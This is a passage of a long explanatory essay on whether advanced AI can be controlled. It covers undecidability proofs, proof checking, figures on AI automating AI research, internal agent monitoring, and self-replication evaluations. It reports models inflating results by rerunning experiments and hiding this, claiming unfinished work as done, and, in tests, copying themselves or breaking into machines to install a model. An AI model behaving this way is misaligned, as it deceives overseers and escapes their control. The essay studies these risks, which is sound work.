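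People can also predict limits without knowing either the moves or the goal. Deep Blue could not move a rook diagonally, however well it played. A bank can't foresee what a customer will buy, but it knows that the card will stop working at the credit limit. In Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, infers that if people can't reliably predict what a very capable system will be able to do, they can't reliably control it. Predictable limits weaken that inference, but it does hold where nobody knows all the ways a system could act. An agent with internet access is such a system, because no list of its possible actions exists like the one the rules of chess give for legal moves.

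The chess argument also assumes that the person predicting the moves has no computer. An identical copy of a deterministic program makes the same move in the same position, so testers can run the copy to find out what the original would do, but only in the situations they think to test. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the argument to agents that build their own successors. An AI system that designed a better one would be in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers, so recursive self-improvement would not remove the problem.

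### Explaining a decision

The argument about explanation comes from Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*:

1. A decision by a large neural network can depend on billions of weights.
2. An explanation that includes them all is accurate, but it is just a copy of the model, and nobody can take it in.
3. An explanation that leaves some out is easier to understand but less accurate.
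4. Therefore some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. It could report the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy adds that people could not fully understand some explanations even if they received them. For example, a chess program might give up its queen because the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies to each move before the last, the full justification contains 3^11, or 177,147, lines of play. A computer can go through them all, but a person can at best grasp the idea behind the sacrifice.

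He supports the argument with a result about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a compressed description of a decision, some decisions have no short and complete explanation. However, this counting argument doesn't identify which strings are incompressible, and trained models are not random strings, because training fits them to regularities in data. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a version that covers any particular model. A perfect explanation must be as complex as the shortest program that reproduces the model, and any simpler explanation must contain some error, though that error could be very small.

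Yampolskiy is less persuasive when he suggests that nobody could understand an idea that required an IQ above 250. IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how difficult ideas are. People also understand things with the help of notes, computers and colleagues.

The argument is weak for safety purposes because it requires complete accuracy. A lender who wants to know whether an applicant's age affected a decision can run the model twice, changing only the age. This answers the question for that applicant without explaining how the model used the other 99 facts. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know whether an agent can copy its own weights can start by checking which files the agent has permission to read.

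A partial explanation of a model is dangerous if it leaves out the harmful decisions. An explanation that correctly predicts 99.99% of a model's decisions is wrong about 100 in every million, and all the harmful ones might be among those 100. Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced system could tell people believable lies tailored to what they can understand. Researchers therefore can't rely only on a system's account of itself, which is one reason they experiment on models' internal workings.

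### Deciding whether a program will do harm

The third argument is a mathematical proof. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) derives it from the halting problem, a classic result about the limits of computers.

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number does not. Running a program can show that it stops, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will, since it might stop a minute later. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines, in a finite time, whether the program stops. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists. A common version of the proof goes like this:

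1. Suppose the procedure exists, and call it Halt.
2. A program is a piece of text, so a program can take the text of any program as its input, including its own.
3. Write a program called Contrary. It takes the text of a program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
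4. Run Contrary on its own text. If Halt's answer is that Contrary stops, Contrary runs forever. If Halt's answer is that it runs forever, it stops.
5. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect detector of harmful programs could be used to build Halt:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always correctly determines whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
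2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation and can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets as far as the harmful action.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops on I.
6. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm therefore can't exist.

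"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) calls a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to decide whether any given program will cause harm. The paper argues that no algorithm can do this for every program, and concludes that containment is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack.

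The proof is correct, but it does not depend on the machine being intelligent. HaltHarm is two instructions long, and the result applies to phone apps as well as superintelligent machines. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without proof that they are safe, and say only that it is not obvious whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

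The result also depends on requiring the right answer for every program. A cautious checker could reject any program that contains the harmful action. It would wrongly block HaltHarm whenever T runs forever, which would be no great loss. Much of the difficulty disappears once a checker may block some harmless programs:

| Checker | Lets harmful programs run | Blocks harmless programs | Can it exist? |
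|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | Never | Always | Yes |
| Allows only programs that come with a valid proof of harmlessness | Never | Sometimes | Yes, if "harm" has a formal definition |
| Always gives the right answer | Never | Never | No |

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result for arbitrary AI systems but recommend building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so in principle someone could test every input. But a network that takes only 1,000 bits, about 125 letters of text, has around 10^301 possible inputs, far too many to test. A more practical design adds a judge program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, though Melo and colleagues concede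 that writing the judge is the hard part. Running the network in a loop, as an agent's harness does, removes the guarantee that the system stops, but a fixed limit on the number of steps restores that guarantee.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, works only for restricted programs such as train-scheduling software. In their view, a superintelligence would need the state of the whole world as its input, and the restrictions would make it useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. This worry is reasonable, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much usefulness a checkable design would lose.

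In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a stronger case by considering systems that change themselves. He accepts that people can in principle verify a fixed system at a given moment, though the check may take impractically long. But he proves that no general procedure can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that lasting safety certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour.

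This result also concerns arbitrary modifications. Developers could require a new proof for each successor and refuse to run any that lacked one. This would delay every generation, so competition would push developers to skip the proofs. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using another AI as supervisor only moves the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need auditing. That is true if the supervisor has to work everything out for itself, but checking a proof that someone else supplies takes far less ability, as mathematicians found in the autumn of 2026.

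### Checking without understanding

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

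In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

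This is possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small part of Lean, the kernel, uses fixed rules to test whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The test doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works or trusting whoever wrote it. The kernel has had at least one bug that threatened its reliability, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Turing and Church's work implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, but Lean doesn't need to decide this because the author has to supply the proof.

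People still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero. Nobody could prove that version, but an author could prove a true statement that differs from the intended one. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Some statements are also long. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

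A checked theorem does not guarantee that the accompanying explanation is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The theorem was sound, but in places the two versions used different arguments and reached different intermediate results. In a simpler test, the researchers asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof of a true inequality into Lean, and it returned a correct proof instead.

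In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman calls belief in a Lean-checked result basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. There is some evidence that AI-written proofs are unusually hard to learn from. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library. Intermediate claims usually organise an argument and let it reuse earlier work, but many of those in OpenAI's proofs did neither.

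The lack of understanding may be temporary. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a prediction that people would eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions. The same commentary said that Claude had already produced a better-written version of one paper on request. Proofs too long for referees to certify also existed before modern AI. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres but could not certify it as a whole, so he turned to computer checking.

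Engineers can apply the same method to software when they can state exactly what it should do. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the data-compression program zlib in Lean and proved that, for every possible input, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem doesn't establish that zlib makes files smaller. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) makes the general point that verification can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right.

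The question "Is this system safe?" is much harder to state formally than a theorem about prime numbers, which concerns objects that mathematicians have defined completely. Safety concerns people, institutions and physical events, and depends on judgements about which harms matter and what risk is acceptable. A formal statement would need a mathematical model of all this, and a proof would cover only what the model included. HaltHarm avoids this difficulty because its harmful action is harmful by definition. Real harm often depends on circumstances. The same chemical instructions may help a factory or a poisoner, and the program that produces them may have no information about who will use them.

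Narrower safety properties can be stated exactly. Engineers could try to prove that an agent's harness never connects to an unapproved address or never runs for more than an hour, without having to explain the model inside it. The proof would assume that the hardware and operating system worked as specified. It also would not cover a persuasive message to someone at an approved address. Vinge expected a confined machine to get itself released through "helpful advice" of that kind.

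## How far AI already builds AI

These arguments concern AI systems far more capable than the people who examine them. Recursive self-improvement could produce such systems, so it matters how much of the work of building AI is already done by AI. Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on this in 2026. The figures are rising fast, but the companies have a commercial interest in them. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released its first account in June. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". AI did much worse in trials run by researchers outside the companies.

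### What the companies measure

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits. The percentage is based on who wrote each line, not on who decided what the software should do or how much the line was worth, so a thousand lines of routine tests count a hundred times as much as ten lines that make training cheaper. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

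In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

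*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

The index measures how staff and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work goes. Progress could still be slow despite a high score if the tasks left to people were the ones delaying the next model. The steep rise since February is also partly due to the scale. Many tasks may have been just below AL4, in which case a modest improvement in the model would have raised them to that level at the same time.

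OpenAI measures success at single tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents completed, on their own, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The results for particular kinds of work, some of them from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), vary widely:

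| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which may not resemble their work as a whole. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a change in which tasks researchers hand over could explain part of the rise. Staff may have learned which jobs agents do well, which would raise the rate even if the models had not improved, or they may have started to delegate harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement.

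The rates also leave out the time people spend checking. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task if the attempt fails. At October's 46% success rate, the expected human time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which saves 29%. At March's 23%, the saving would be only 6%. If a proper check took an hour and a half, delegating would take longer than doing the task unaided, even at October's rate. The agents therefore save much more time for a researcher who checks quickly, or who doesn't check.

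OpenAI's researchers clearly find AI agents worth using. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. According to Infobae, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. The models have not improved nearly as fast. A Russian article reports that frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index and different periods, and most of the growth in agent use is too recent to have influenced many of the models. Still, the figures show at most a mild acceleration so far.

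### Trials from outside

Independent testers have had trouble measuring these models. METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. METR's estimate of the length of software task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the estimates as 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR still concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible.

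*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could match a recent human invention it had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to devise a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, and compared their gains with SDPO's. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips and no internet access.

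Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and it raised its score partly by means that Epoch AI did not accept. Adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and they think even this came from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of about one point, the best of 20 will on average be nearly two points above the mean, even if the method is useless. Both models recognised the problem in their reasoning, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

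Newer models that already knew about SDPO did better, but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also fell short. A shortage of ideas therefore can't fully explain the models' shortfall. These results cover a single invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

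Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a whole research question instead of a score to raise. They took the questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's two papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

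The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining days documenting that nothing worked. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

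Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents reported their negative results honestly and did not cheat significantly in these runs, whereas Epoch AI did find significant cheating in its trial. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The trial has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities at frontier AI research. That restriction may also partly explain Fable 5's poor result in Epoch AI's trial, but not Sol's.

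### Short tasks and open questions

Agents do best when a program can score each attempt. Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise of making the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The model can measure the code's speed after every change, so it can try hundreds of changes and keep the few that help.

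A research question gives no such signal. Someone has to decide what would count as an answer, whether a failed test means the idea is wrong or the test was flawed, and when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues tried to supply a signal by having other AI systems review the agents' drafts. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but no more interesting.

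Epoch AI's agents failed in its trial even though they had a score, partly because they found it easier to exploit noise in the score than to improve the method. Epoch AI also set a much higher standard than OpenAI. OpenAI counts an ordinary task as a success if the agent completes it, while Epoch AI compared its agents' work with an invention good enough to publish.

A project's length matters too, because errors accumulate. An agent that succeeds at each step 79% of the time, and can't recover from a failure, will complete a ten-step project about 9% of the time. In daily work, a researcher notices the failed step and corrects it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report of 6 September with the same main title, found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The outside trials removed almost all of that help.

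The models' ages may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI's October figures cover newer models than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested. But Anthropic's best result on an open problem, from April, fits the same pattern. The problem was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

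Anthropic argues that the weakness at open questions may not matter much, because most progress in AI is incremental: researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. OpenAI has offered one example of a model helping to build another. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. But Luna is weaker than Sol, and an intelligence explosion requires stronger successors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

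If Anthropic is right, the tasks that remain with people will limit how fast AI research can go. If setting direction took 5% of researchers' time and AI made the other 95% instantaneous, the same researchers could work at most 20 times as fast, and less if they had to wait for chips to run experiments. Whether such a speed-up would lead to further speed-ups depends on how much progress additional research yields.

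### Who sets the goals and who reads the work

People still set nearly all the goals. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's coding agents, according to the company's September report. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in March that AI could finish experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but that he would not let it "design the whole thing" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*).

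By November this had begun to change slightly. According to Infobae, researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Pre-training researchers working on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

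Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, it shows that the models are improving, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

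It is harder to establish how much of the work people still read. At the rate Anthropic reports, an engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read the same share. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once AI writes all the code. It has already added an automated reviewer, also Claude, that reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that expert engineers had missed and that led to incidents on claude.ai.

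People see even less of what the agents do along the way. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software checks each action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If these figures describe the same transcripts, people read about one in every one to two million. That could be enough if the software ranks transcripts well, but people will not learn of kinds of misconduct the software does not recognise.

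Much of the evidence about AI's performance also comes from AI. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May, as judged by another Claude. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to decide whether agents succeeded, and excludes unclear cases. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work, according to Business Today. The trial by Kirgis and colleagues gives some idea of how large that risk is. The AI reviewer noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, but it listed the fatal ones among minor complaints and mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts scored lower.

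Finding out what an agent did can take longer than the agent's own work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the team behind the trial spent more than a hundred hours on the logs to understand why the agents had failed. The agents' papers were so hard to read that the team asked the agents to rewrite them, and one expert still found the result "dense and heavily hedged". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a similar problem at OpenAI, where work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

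Delegating work to AI may also leave staff knowing less about their own systems. OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for less technical help, and one team has stopped holding sessions to provide it. This saves time, but people also learned how the infrastructure worked from those conversations. An Anthropic employee told the company that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single anonymous remark, and the same person described other days when everything worked.

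Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could check how Claude rates its own share of the work. With 30,000 agents running at once, they would probably need AI to help them read the records.

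## Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

Anthropic's 30,000 agents run on computers the company controls, so its staff can switch them off even if people read little of the agents' work. An AI system that could copy itself onto other people's computers would weaken that safeguard. Researchers have tested for this ability since 2023. Since then, the best systems have gone from failing many of the necessary steps to completing a simple version of the whole task in four out of five attempts. Much of the dispute about these tests is about steps the researchers did for the AI system.

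### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Megan Kinniment and co-authors at METR, then known as ARC Evals, coined the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in *Evaluating language-model agents on realistic autonomous tasks* (2023). It means an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, make copies of itself and adapt to new problems outside the laboratory. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, summarise the process that Kinniment and co-authors had in mind:

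1. The agent makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
2. It uses the money to obtain more computing power.
3. It installs its own weights and harness on the new machines and makes improvements to itself.
4. It recognises when a strategy is failing and tries another.

Self-replication is only part of the third step. A system could be good at copying itself and still lack ARA if somebody else had to supply every machine.

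The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the ability differently. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, has four parts:

- Resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies.
- Weights: getting them out of the place where the developer keeps them.
- Setting up: installing and starting a working copy on a new machine.
- Persistence: keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control for long periods.

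Kinniment and co-authors did not require an agent to take its weights from its developer. This step is trivial for an open-weight model, but it may be the hardest part of copying itself for a closed model.

The 2023 study had 12 tasks. One gave the agent an Amazon cloud account and required it to rent a server and install GPT-J, a small open-weight model. Another required it to write a new language-model agent. The agents could use a command line, browse the web and recover from some mistakes, but they got stuck in loops, invented facts, made unrealistic plans and misdiagnosed errors.

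Google DeepMind and OpenAI ran similar tests on their own models in 2024, again as separate tasks, and reported little risk. OpenAI found that its o1 model left major parts of the work undone without its output mentioning this, even in runs that passed the automatic check. In several of those runs, it installed an easier model than the one the task named.

### The Fudan trials

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai thought that the companies had underestimated their models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they tested self-replication from start to finish with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They gave each model a harness with a command line and told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model and the harness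 was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

The researchers gave no directions, so the models had to identify from their own files which programs to start and in what order. Some trials took more than 30 steps. In three trials Llama never found a way to do this, and in one it started a dummy server in place of the model. In another failed trial, a system ended the attempt by shutting down its own model in response to a suspected conflict between programs.

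Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for nine successes in ten, and 24% to 76% for five. The main trials took place on a single isolated machine with eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), so the system never had to copy itself to another machine. Pan and colleagues say they had earlier seen a system copy itself between two connected computers with mid-range GPUs.

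The March 2025 follow-up tested 32 models, with 1.7 billion to 123 billion weights, again in ten trials each. This time the agent had to copy itself into a second container on the same server. A container is a sealed software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The researchers supplied the login details but left some necessary software off the list that came with the agent's files, so that the agent would have to notice what was missing.

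Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, although the paper gives the number as nine in places. Mistral Large, which has 123 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B both succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5 14B, which runs on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Success rates rose with general ability (correlation 0.69), and no model below a certain score on a general benchmark succeeded. General progress in AI seems to have been enough to produce the skill, without anyone training models for it.

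In another test, Pan and colleagues made the second machine harder to use. Qwen2.5 72B installed missing software, stopped programs that were in its way and deleted files to free disk space. The researchers report successful runs but no success rate, so the test shows that the model could do these things but not how often it would.

The Fudan task is easy for a person. The paper lists the whole procedure for a human operator in five short steps, and a script could carry them out without AI. The result is informative because the models found the steps themselves and dealt with errors. An agent with that skill could cope with an unfamiliar machine on which a fixed script would fail.

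### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, deals less with complete self-copying than with the steps that the Fudan trials left out. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly.

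The 50% is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts passes that mark (1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.52). Low reliability may not matter for a step that an agent can repeat without anyone noticing, but it matters a great deal for taking weights from a company's servers, where the first failure could alert the company.

The two published accounts of RepliBench give the same main results but different numbers of models and tasks. AISI writes that it tested seven models and charts the five strongest, while the paper's abstract mentions only five. AISI's text gives 65 tasks, but its diagram and the abstract give 86, which is probably the final figure.

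The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a server or making a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching identity card for an invented person. Many tried to draw the card from simple shapes. Financial companies use such checks on new customers, so an agent that can't pass them would probably need a human accomplice to open an account. AISI expected this barrier to weaken soon, because better image generators had come out since it ran the tests. The models also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running.

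AISI concludes from the benchmark that a model probably can't replicate on its own if it can't do all the parts, but that a model that can do each part might still fail to combine them. The scores may also be too low, because some models reported finishing tasks they had never started, and some noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to go on.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades self-replication on a scale from 0 to 5, from copying a file in the same folder to managing copies across many systems, and grades persistence on a second scale. Eight models attempted five tasks each and completed 26 of the 40, but the tasks went no higher than level 2 on either scale. Agents had to copy their program but not their weights, and the containers had only about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for a large model. The overall score also rewards speed and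 economy so heavily that Gemini 2.5 Pro came last after completing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first after completing two. The number of completed tasks is therefore a better guide to ability than the ranking.

AISI has since reported that the success rate in its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures are from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, as cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

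### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a computer and then install a complete, working model there. None of the tests described above required both steps. Each target was a machine running a web application with one deliberate security flaw. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and what to do there, but not what the flaw was. A run succeeded if a newly installed model on the target responded to requests.

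Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT could not access theirs, so they installed a surrogate copy, a different model used in place of their own weights. The surrogate was always Qwen3.5 122B.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Surrogate | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
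| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Surrogate | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Surrogate | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Surrogate | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Surrogate | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

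The widely reported figures of 81% and 33% exclude runs in which the model refused. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring ability, but it makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are several releases old, and newer models would probably do better on the same targets.

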